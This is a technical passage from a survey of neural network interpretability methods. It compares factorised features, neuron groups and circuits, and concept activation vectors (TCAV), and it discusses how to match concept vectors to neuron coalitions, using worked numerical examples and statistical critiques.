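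$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, with a weight for every neuron. Each row of $Y$ gives how strongly one feature is present at each token. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, so features can only be added together. The weights in $Z$ can have either sign, which is why the name includes "semi".

In a layer of three neurons, a "sport" feature might have weights (2, 1, 0) and a "music" feature weights (0, 1, −1), so the middle neuron belongs to both. The activations are (2, 1, 0) on a token where sport is present with strength 1, (0, 2, −2) where music is present with strength 2, and (2, 2, −1) where both are present with strength 1. The algorithm receives only the activations and has to find the weights and strengths. It starts from random numbers and improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn to reduce the squared error. It keeps only the largest few weights in each feature and sets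 the rest to zero, so that each feature picks out a limited group of neurons. Multiplying the feature by $W_{down}$ gives the direction in which this group moves the residual stream.

Naming a feature is straightforward because its row of $Y$ shows which texts it was strongest on. Shafran and colleagues gave those texts to GPT-4o-mini and asked for a description. They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not, and compared the layer's activations on each sentence with the feature. For more than three quarters of the features, activations on the sentences that fitted the description matched the feature more closely.

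They also tested whether features could steer the model, using Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The model continued the prompt "I think that" while they amplified a feature at seven strengths and with both signs, with eight continuations for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the feature's description and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and each feature kept its best result. The method had two main rivals:

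- Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. Shafran and colleagues used publicly available ones trained on the block's output, and also trained small ones on the same activations as their own method.
- Difference-in-means needs labelled examples. It takes the average activations on 72 sentences that express a concept and subtracts the average on 72 neutral sentences.

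The factorised features steered better than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and they often matched or beat difference-in-means. The second result is more surprising, since difference-in-means is given the concept in advance. But it learned each concept from sentences that a language model had written to fit another method's description, so a vague description would have hurt it. In the later layers, the descriptions were also based on the words that a feature's direction promotes, so it is less impressive that steering with the feature produces those words. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their small autoencoders might do better with more tuning, that they tried fewer than 500 features per layer, and that a different random start can lead to different features.

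### Groups linked by functional interaction

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers, where a neuron is usually a whole filter. They start at the output neuron for one class, such as "bee", and work backwards. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, then look in the previous layer for up to 16 neurons whose removal would change that set of patches the most. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's influence with integrated gradients, a method that scales activations up from zero in small steps and adds up the effect on the target neuron.

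The next step allows groups to overlap. A neuron's 50 patches may show several different things, so the algorithm first sorts them into sets of similar patches. It then compares these sets across all the selected neurons and puts two neurons in the same group if any of their sets match. A neuron that responds to petals and to fur can therefore belong to both a petal group and a fur group. GPT-4o names each group from its patches.

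The "functional interactions" in the paper's title are between groups in neighbouring layers. Neurons belong to the same group because they respond to similar patches. Chowdhury and colleagues cite NeurFlow as an example of clustering by statistical proximity. This is a fair description of the grouping step, but it leaves out the selection by influence that comes before it.

Cao and colleagues tested the groups on pictures that a standard classifier, ResNet50, had wrongly labelled as bees. Groups for "pink petals" and "green background" were highly active on most of these pictures. When the researchers switched off the neurons in those groups, the model stopped predicting "bee", while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The images whose "bee" score fell most after the researchers removed a group showed the feature in that group's name. This supports the names better than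 the patches alone.

They also measure how active a group is by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. This suits the idea that the neurons work jointly, because the geometric mean is low if any member is inactive. For values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary mean is 0.60. Chowdhury and colleagues use the ordinary mean for their coalitions, so a coalition can look active when one of its supposedly necessary members is inactive.

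### Circuits of neurons chosen by attribution

A circuit is the part of a network that produces one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by how sensitive the model's verb preference is to that activation. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

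To test a circuit, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and checked whether the preference remained. They also ran the reverse test by ablating the circuit. About 100 of the model's roughly 450,000 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

Sparse autoencoders did no better. Earlier comparisons had suggested that a circuit made of neurons needs far more units than one made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues point out that those comparisons used the block's output, after $W_{down}$ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, and a better way of calculating sensitivity closed the remaining gap. Another advantage of neurons is that they are the network's own parts. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly,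 so some of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. The result is for short sentences built from templates, and "sparse" here means only that few neurons are needed, not that each has a clear meaning.

A second experiment is more relevant to naming. The model was asked questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected from the group's name. Changing the activation of just one neuron, in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, which makes it a good example of a single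 neuron worth naming. The experiment gives less evidence about the other 234 neurons, because the researchers chose the 23 for having meaningful descriptions.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that automates the sorting, came closest to a direct rival of named coalitions. For each neuron in a circuit, it calculates which input tokens drive the neuron and which output words the neuron promotes. It puts two neurons in the same group only if they are alike in both respects, and its groups do not overlap. Language models then propose descriptions of each group and score them by how well they predict the group's actual effects. On the state capitals task, these descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for descriptions written by people. The language models had an advantage because they could propose several descriptions and keep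 the best-scoring one.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which a language model sorts the parts of a circuit into groups by reading their descriptions. Sorting about 80 parts costs 3 to 6 cents. Each group is named before its members are chosen, so every group has a name even if its members don't work together.

### What an unweighted set adds

Researchers can already name single neurons and freely overlapping weighted combinations of neurons. A coalition is a plain list of neurons, and each neuron appears on only one list. Chowdhury and colleagues justify treating a coalition as a unit by the effects its neurons have together. They argue that sparse autoencoders separate mixed-up features but do not capture nonlinear dependencies between neurons, so coalitions and sparse autoencoders complement each other.

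Some independent evidence suggests that joint effects matter. Cao and colleagues removed random combinations of up to 50 neurons and compared the change in a target neuron's favourite patches with the sum of the removed neurons' separate influence scores. The two correlated well for single neurons, but less well as the combinations grew. Interactions between neurons would produce this pattern, but a limit in the measure could also produce it, because a neuron cannot lose more than its 50 patches.

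In the coalition experiments, much of the advantage over clustering does not come from joint effects. The OCA score is close to a plain correlation between activations. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the best match with a search-engine statistic had an R² of 0.15 for hierarchical clustering, 0.44 for OCA coalitions and 0.61 for PAS coalitions. A score based on activation similarity was therefore enough for more than half of the improvement, probably because of the algorithm that forms the groups. Only the increase from 0.44 to 0.61 could reflect something that activations don't capture, and the doubts about what PAS measures apply to it.

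Averaging can also produce a high R² when the neurons don't interact. Suppose each of 28 neurons has a correlation of only 0.3 with query-term coverage, which is an R² of 0.09, and the rest of its activation is independent noise. The noise mostly cancels in the average, which has an R² of about 0.73. The higher R² is a good reason to name the group instead of its members, but it doesn't show that the neurons depend on each other.

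Chowdhury and colleagues compared coalitions with random groups and clusters, but not with the best single neuron in each coalition or with factorised features. Those comparisons are needed to settle whether the coalition is the right unit to name. If one neuron matched query-term coverage as well as all 28 together, there would be little reason to name the coalition. If a weighted combination of the same neurons did much better, the name should include the weights.

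### A neuron that serves two concepts

Assigning each neuron to one group loses nothing if each neuron has only one function. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 19 that has more than one. Its activation is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive, though less cleanly, on plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. In one of the verb tasks, it had the largest effect of any neuron at the subject noun.

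A simplified case shows what the coalition method does with such a neuron. Four neurons respond only to concept P, four respond only to concept Q, and a shared neuron responds to both. A neuron's activation is 1 when a concept it responds to is present and 0 otherwise. Both concepts are rare and never occur together, but P is twice as common as Q. The shared neuron's activations then correlate at about 0.82 with those of the P neurons and about 0.58 with those of the Q neurons, so its best partners depend on how often each concept appears in the data. The four P neurons correlate perfectly with one another, so the best three partners for each are the other three, and the same is true of the Q neurons. If the algorithm samples all the relevant groups, it outputs the P neurons as one group, the Q neurons as another, and the shared neuron by itself.

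Suppose all the neurons contribute equally to the output. Ablating the coalition named P then removes only four fifths of the network's response to P, and ablating the Q coalition has the same effect on the response to Q. With less complete sampling, the shared neuron might end up in the P coalition. Ablating that coalition would remove all of the response to P but also a fifth of the response to Q, which the name would not indicate. If the shared neuron responded negatively to P, as the layer 19 neuron does to plural subjects, it would correlate negatively with the P neurons, and the method would count it as redundant with them. A factorised feature avoids the problem because the shared neuron can have a positive weight for Q and a negative one for P.

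Overlap between groups of neurons matters less when concepts are built from common parts. Shafran and colleagues found seven features for the days of the week, which shared a core set of neurons but also had some of their own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that only Monday used raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other days by 0.1 to 1.2. Amplifying the other days' own neurons had much the same effect, though Thursday's also raised "Wednesday" slightly.

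These neurons could be divided into eight separate groups without much loss, and the coalition method might find them. If the days are equally common and each is rare, a core neuron would correlate at only about 0.38 with a neuron that responds to one day, but very highly with other core neurons. The groups would need careful naming, however. The group used only for Monday distinguishes Monday from the other days once the core has signalled a day of the week, so it does not represent Monday by itself. A researcher who tested it against ordinary texts about Mondays could easily miss this and name it "Monday".

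How often neurons serve unrelated concepts is uncertain. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of single neurons into "channels", nearby directions that each strongly favour a small set of words. They report that removing one channel weakened a neuron's response to some inputs but not others. For 71 percent of the channels in layer 18 of Llama 3.1, the neuron responded more strongly to sentences that fitted the channel's description than to neutral ones. This suggests that neurons serve unrelated concepts beyond the early layers, where Chowdhury and colleagues place the problem. But the method searches for 50 channels in every weight vector, so finding many of them does not show that a neuron has many functions, and several channels may be variants of one concept. Some researchers argued in 2026 that most neurons have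 one main function. If so, a partition would misplace only a minority of neurons.

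## What a concept activation vector is and what it measures

A coalition is a group of neurons that still needs a name. To build a concept activation vector (CAV), a researcher instead starts with a named concept, collects examples of it, and obtains a weight for every neuron in a layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018, introduced CAVs for image classifiers. It also introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which estimates how a concept influences a network's output.

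### Building the vector

Kim and colleagues build a vector for a concept such as "striped" in five steps:

1. They collect positive examples, such as photos of striped objects.
2. They collect negative examples, usually random photos.
3. They run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
4. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
5. They take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the positive examples.

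For an activation vector $a$, the classifier computes $v \cdot a + b$ and predicts "striped" if the result is positive. The boundary is where the result is zero, and the weight vector $v$ is at right angles to it. In a layer with two neurons, the boundary is a line and $v$ is an arrow across it. A CAV is the weight vector of a linear probe, usually scaled to length 1.

The concept does not have to be a label the network has learned. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues downloaded 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that "arms" mattered more than the others. This agreed with earlier visualisations, where a picture optimised to excite a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight. The method also works on text. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, built vectors in two language models from hand-picked lists of positive,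 negative and neutral adjectives.

### The TCAV score

The next step measures whether moving along the vector changes the output. For an input $x$ and a class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score changes as each activation increases. If the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one zebra photo is (1, −0.5), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another photo is (−1, 1), the sensitivity is −0.2 and the same step lowers the score.

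The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photos have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the model's zebra output for every photo gets a 1, whether the increase is tiny or large. Models that rank passages, like those of Chowdhury and colleagues, have one output and no classes, so a researcher would have to decide which query–passage pairs to count.

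### Testing the score against chance

Any set of examples, even random photos, produces a vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train the classifier 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept makes no difference. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass the test.

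*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random "concepts", whose positive examples are random too. The two versions can disagree, for example when the gradients of all the photos in a class point in nearly the same direction. Almost any vector then scores close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether it points along or against that direction. The 500 vectors share their positive examples, so they resemble one another and tend to get similar scores. Their average score can be far from 0.5 even if the concept is meaningless, and the concept will then be significant in a test against 0.5. A test against random concepts would show that such scores are common.

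Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found this kind of failure in GoogLeNet. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark", two pairings that seemed unrelated, and every concept was significant under the t-test. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that mark examples as having the concept, trains a new vector on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. This test gave false positives in 5 percent of cases for aprons and 13 percent for sharks, and in none after correcting for the number of tests.

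Only intuition suggests that the pairings were unrelated, and a network might use colour to recognise aprons. Still, a test that everything passes provides no evidence, so researchers naming coalitions should use the permutation test.

### An experiment with a known answer

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV in a case where they could measure what the network relied on. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. They then tested each network on photos without captions to see how much it depended on the object.

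For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the object rose too.

Kim and colleagues then gave 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction, for the networks with fully reliable and fully random captions. People correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important in only 52 percent of cases, when guessing would give 50 percent. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always answered correctly when they had TCAV scores, but people in the original experiment saw only saliency maps.

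The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can separate two very different sources of information, but weaker evidence that it works for subtle concepts. The positive examples for the object concept were photos of the class itself, so the concept "cab" was almost the same as the output "cab". A concept such as "query-term coverage" may be much harder to separate from similar concepts.

### Decoding, sensitivity and use

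Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can decode the concept from the layer | The classifier's accuracy on new examples | Whether later layers read the concept |
| The output is sensitive to the vector's direction | The TCAV score, if it passes a sound test | Whether the concept moves real activations in that direction |
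| The network uses the concept | Changing the concept, or the activations that carry it, and measuring the output | How the network computes with it |

Kim and colleagues tested the classifiers on new examples, a third as many as they had used for training. Classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. Like any probe, these classifiers show where the information is available but not whether the network uses it.

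The TCAV score measures sensitivity, because it comes from the gradient. The gradient describes an extremely small step from the current activations, and that step may lead to activations that no real input produces. Calculating the score doesn't change the concept in any input. In the caption experiment, the evidence that the networks used the object came from the photos without captions.

Pfau and colleagues tested more directly whether a network's sensitivity to a concept matches its use of that concept. They trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, which encouraged it to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and measured how much the prediction changed. The sensitivities from TCAV had no reliable relation to these changes (a rank correlation of −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement).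 Their own measure, which moves the activations a fixed distance along the vector and runs the rest of the network on the result, had a correlation of 0.85 with the changes.

Their comparison is demanding for TCAV because it concerns single images, and Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for whole classes. On a second dataset, clothing images with artificial textures, the fixed-length step had a smaller advantage. It ordered pairs of images correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for TCAV.

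A network may also use a concept without relying on it alone. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score measures how much of a network's accuracy above guessing remains when predictions use only its concept scores. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, guessing is right 50 percent, and the best predictions from the concept scores are right 70 percent. The completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. The score applies to a whole set of concepts because the last concept added can greatly improve the predictions. If the output depends on whether an odd number of features is present, knowing all but one of the features is no better than guessing.

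### Classifier weights and the difference of means

A classifier's weights are chosen to separate two sets of examples. They can be large for neurons that have nothing to do with the concept. Consider two neurons with activations

$$a_1 = s + d, \qquad a_2 = d$$

where $s$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distractor, such as brightness, that varies independently of $s$. Neuron 1 responds to both, and neuron 2 responds only to the distractor. Because $a_1 - a_2 = s$, the best classifier has weights (1, −1), which separate the two sets perfectly. Neuron 2 receives half the squared weight even though its activation is uncorrelated with the concept.

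The difference of class means gives a different vector, (1, 0), because the average activation of neuron 1 is higher by 1 when the concept is present, while that of neuron 2 is the same. This vector is better for finding which neurons carry the concept, but (1, −1) is better for detecting the concept in a new input, because the distractor also affects neuron 1's activation and makes it less reliable on its own.

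Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) discuss this problem for brain scans in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a function originates, and a classifier's weights may point to the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a "filter" and the direction in which the signal moves the data a "pattern".

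A filter $w$ can be converted into a pattern with the formula $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Brain researchers still use it, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. If $s$ has variance 0.25 and $d$ has variance 1, the formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

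which is the direction (1, 0) again.

The size of the distortion depends on the noise. If neuron 2 carries half of the distractor ($a_2 = d/2$), the best weights are (1, −2), and neuron 2 gets four fifths of the squared weight despite being irrelevant. If neuron 2 carries all of $d$ plus independent noise of the same variance, the best weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and its share falls to one fifth. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), filter and pattern coincide only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

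The choice of vector also affects TCAV. Suppose the output is $-a_2$, which equals $-d$. Its gradient is (0, −1), so its sensitivity along the filter (1, −1) is positive for every input, and the TCAV score is 1 even though the output doesn't depend on the concept. If the output is instead $a_1 + a_2$, which rises with the concept, its sensitivity along the filter is 1 − 1 = 0. Along the pattern (1, 0), the sensitivity is correctly 0 for the first output and 1 for the second.

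Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same problem in image networks. They computed their vectors with a formula for the pattern, which reduces to the difference of means when examples either have the concept or lack it. To get a known direction for comparison, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photo with and without a timestamp. The pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets, though the weights were better at separating examples with the concept from those without it. This comparison favours the pattern somewhat, because the known direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

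Another experiment didn't depend on that choice of direction. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on data in which timestamps appeared only on melanoma images, then retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp vector. An attribution method traced 62 percent of the original network's predictions to the timestamp area. Retraining reduced this to between 54 and 60 percent with vectors from four kinds of classifier, and to 26 percent with the pattern. The gains were small in two other networks. In one of them, ResNet18, retraining with the pattern also reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76.

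A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so it needs sets that differ in little except the concept. If the distractor is, say, 0.5 higher on average in the positive examples, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), while the classifier's weights stay at (1, −1).

Neuron 2 may still matter to the network. A later layer could subtract $a_2$ from $a_1$ to get a clean reading of the concept, and removing neuron 2 would then damage that reading. A coalition might contain both neurons because they work together, although only neuron 1 carries the concept. A name for the group should make clear whether each neuron carries the concept or the neurons work together to produce a reading of it.

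### How much the vector changes from run to run

Two researchers who use the same network and concept can get quite different vectors because their negative examples will differ. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) measured this in large image networks. For each concept, they trained 30 classifiers, each with the same 60 positive images but a different set of 60 random negatives. They then compared the vectors by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network.

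FastCAV skips the classifier and takes the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the positive ones. The average of all examples lies on the line between the two class averages, so this vector always has the same direction as the difference of means. FastCAV was about 46 times faster than the classifier with about the same accuracy, and the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs rose to between 0.60 and 0.83.

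Those cosines look less impressive against a baseline in which the 60 "concept" images are also random. Each vector is then the average of the same 60 positives minus the average of a new set of negatives. The two averages contribute about equally, and only the negatives change between runs, so the expected cosine is about 0.5. Some of the agreement between runs therefore comes from reusing the positive examples. A fairer test of stability would draw new positives too.

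Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV matches the usual classifier under strong assumptions, including that the activations in each class vary equally in all directions. These assumptions fail in the two-neuron example, but in real networks the FastCAV and classifier vectors were still similar, with an average cosine of 0.81 to 0.90. This is probably because the layers had more than 100,000 activations and the researchers used only 120 examples, far too few for a classifier to learn how the activations vary together. The two vectors could differ much more with thousands of examples and only a few neurons, such as the members of one coalition.

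Using more random negative examples makes a CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. They confirm this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with N from 10 to 300. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as is practical.

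Their theorem keeps the positive examples fixed, so it leaves out the error from sampling them. If a concept has 30 positive examples and 3,000 negatives, and both sets vary equally, the positives account for about 99 percent of the sampling variance in a difference of means, so collecting more negatives would barely reduce it. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, which they found was enough for high accuracy. High accuracy is easier to reach than a stable direction, so a researcher who wants to interpret individual weights probably needs more.

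Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores, unlike that of the vectors, often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photos always have positive sensitivity, 20 always have negative sensitivity, and the other 20 are borderline and switch sign together. The score is then 0.8 in some runs and 0.6 in others, however precise the vector becomes. If both scores are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.1, and averaging 25 independent runs reduces it to 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of negatives when the aim is a stable score.

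### Layers, example sets and entangled concepts

Repeated runs do not remove differences caused by the researcher's choices. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues derive conditions under which vectors for the same concept in different layers are inconsistent. Adding the "striped" vector in an early layer and running the network forward may produce different activations from adding a later layer's own "striped" vector there. TCAV can then score a concept as important in one layer and unimportant in another. Their vectors also depended on where the concept appeared in the image, and they recommend testing for this. In text, a vector could depend on whether a query word comes early or late in a passage.

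How easy a concept is to decode also changes between layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked texture concepts by how early in training and how well a vector could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of a ResNet50 network and 32nd in the last. A vector from one layer is therefore a poor basis for naming a coalition in another layer, even a nearby one.

The vector also depends on the dataset that supplies the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept built from different example sets can have a low cosine similarity. A researcher can check for this by building the vector twice, from independently collected examples, and comparing the two.

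Vectors for related concepts often unavoidably point in similar directions, a problem called entanglement. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, which share everything that distinguishes hair from other things. To reduce entanglement, they use a relative CAV, which takes examples of related concepts as its negatives. For "striped", the negatives would be dotted and meshed textures instead of random photos. The resulting vector drops much of what the textures share and keeps what distinguishes stripes.

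Yeh and colleagues note that a relative vector is most useful for finding out which of several concepts matters most, and less useful for finding out whether any of them matters at all. For a coalition, a "medical advice" vector trained against random text might mostly detect formal writing. Using legal advice as the negative instead would remove much of the formality, but also whatever belongs to advice in general.

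*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) proposes another way to compare two concepts. The method finds pairs of examples, one from each concept, that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. It computes the direction from one member of each pair to the other, then looks for the single vector most similar to all these directions. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, these vectors almost always raised the target digit's score more than CAVs did. Turning a 0 into a 2 also took a smaller change along the boundary vector than along the CAV.

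The digits were the classes that the network had learned to recognise, so the experiments provide little evidence about concepts it was never trained to label. A larger effect on the output also does not prove that a concept vector is better, because the gradient of the output is the direction with the largest effect for a small step, and it need not correspond to any human concept. In a larger image network, the number of usable pairs fell in later layers, leaving fewer directions to fit.

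Wenkmann and Garreau also describe concept activation regions, which replace the straight boundary with a curved one for concepts that a linear classifier cannot separate. These regions stabilize at a similar rate, but the computation they require grows with the square of the number of negative examples. They are less useful for naming neurons because a curved boundary does not give each neuron a single weight.

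None of these methods can verify that a vector represents the intended concept. If most of the striped photos show animals, adding more random negatives will only make the vector for "striped animals" more stable.

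## How a concept vector could be matched to a coalition

A CAV has a weight for every neuron in a layer, whereas a coalition is a list of members without weights. The two can never be equal, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a match. There are at least four options:

- **Weight share:** how much of the vector's weight falls on the group's members.
- **Group classifier:** how well a classifier that reads only the members detects the concept.
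- **Average activation:** how closely the members' average follows the concept.
- **Masked sensitivity:** how much the output responds to the part of the vector that lies on the members.

For all four methods, the vector should come from the activations of the coalition's own layer, before $W_{down}$ mixes the neurons. Chowdhury and colleagues used only the average activation, with search-engine statistics in place of a concept vector. Earlier work on image networks used methods close to the weight share and the group classifier.

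### The vector's weight inside the group

The weight share of a coalition $C$ in a layer of $n$ neurons is

$$\mathrm{share}(C)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}u_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j^2}$$

where $u_i$ is neuron $i$'s weight after a correction for scale. If the vector consists of classifier weights $w_i$, the correction is $u_i = w_i\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. A neuron with tiny activations needs a large weight to have any effect, and without the correction it would look important for that reason alone. Suppose neuron X has a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and neuron Y has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. X holds 99 percent of the squared weight before the correction and 20 percent after it.

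For a difference of means $d_i$, the correction is to divide by $\sigma_i$ instead, giving $u_i = d_i/\sigma_i$, because neurons with large activations also tend to have large differences. This version is better suited to finding which neurons carry a concept, since a classifier can give weight to neurons that have nothing to do with it.

A random group of $|C|$ neurons has an expected share of $|C|/n$, whatever the weights are. For an average coalition of 28 neurons in a layer of 14,000, this is 0.2 percent, so a coalition with 3 percent of the squared weight has 15 times its chance share. But a single neuron might hold 2.9 percent, and then any group that contained it would do about as well. Since the coalitions divide up the whole layer, one of them must contain that neuron. The coalitions' shares also add up to 1, so some coalition will exceed its chance share for practically any vector,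 even one learned from random examples. The average for random groups is therefore not enough. A researcher should also check how often a random group of the same size reaches the coalition's share, and repeat the test with vectors learned from shuffled labels.

The best precedent is *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which studied how image networks represent concepts across several filters. Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with the image classifier AlexNet and used BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts such as colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer, so that the weighted combination could either detect whether an image contained the concept (classification) or mark the pixels that showed it (segmentation).

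Fong and Vedaldi measured a filter's contribution to a concept as $|w_k|/\lVert w\rVert_1$, its absolute weight divided by the sum of all absolute weights. Adding this up over a group's members would give another version of the weight share, less dominated by the largest weights than the version that squares them.

They also compared each filter's weight with how well that filter alone marked the concept. The two were correlated at the 1 percent significance level for 79 to 82 percent of concepts in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, but for only 47 percent in its first. So in the later layers, a large positive weight usually meant that the filter carried the concept, although in theory irrelevant neurons can also have large weights.

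In the last of these layers, their segmentation vectors for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and those for "dog" and "horse" had 0.73. A coalition with a large share of the "dog" vector would therefore probably have a large share of the "cat" vector too, and "four-legged animal" might be a more accurate name. The closest concepts also depended on the task. Among the vectors learned for classification, "muzzle" was the closest to "dog".

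A high weight share shows that the vector relies on these neurons more than on others, but not that they are enough to detect the concept, because the rest of the weight may be essential. A low share does not rule a coalition out either. If four of its neurons carry exactly the same information as four neurons elsewhere, a classifier might divide the weight equally between the two sets or put nearly all of it on either one, depending on how the researcher trained it.

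### A classifier that reads only the group

The group classifier avoids this dependence on the rest of the layer. The researcher records only the members' activations $g_C(x)$, fits a new linear classifier to them, and measures its accuracy on new examples. It predicts that the concept is present when

$$w_C\cdot g_C(x)+b>0$$

To find out whether the accuracy is unusual, the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on $R$ random groups of the same size and calculates

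$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random groups at least as accurate}}{1+R}$$

The random groups need to be the same size as the coalition because a larger group gives a classifier more inputs. Matching the size also controls for overfitting. A classifier that fits 150 weights to 120 examples will learn some chance patterns, but so will the classifiers for random groups of 150 neurons.

A random group of neurons can classify images almost as accurately as the whole layer it comes from. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained linear probes on random subsets of the last layer before the output in image networks. In ResNet50, a random 20 percent of the 2,048 neurons came within 5 percent of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. About 205 random neurons were enough for 90 percent of the full accuracy.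 On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, reaching 90 percent took 80 percent of the neurons. A coalition of 200 neurons that detects an easy concept well may therefore be no better than a random 200, while the same accuracy on a harder concept could be informative.

Most coalitions are much smaller than the subsets in that study, and Nanda and colleagues found that a subset must exceed some threshold size to do nearly as well as the full layer. Random groups of 28 neurons out of 14,000 may do badly, which would make the test easier to pass. The random neurons should also be about as active as the coalition's members. Otherwise the coalition could do better just because many neurons in the random groups are barely active.

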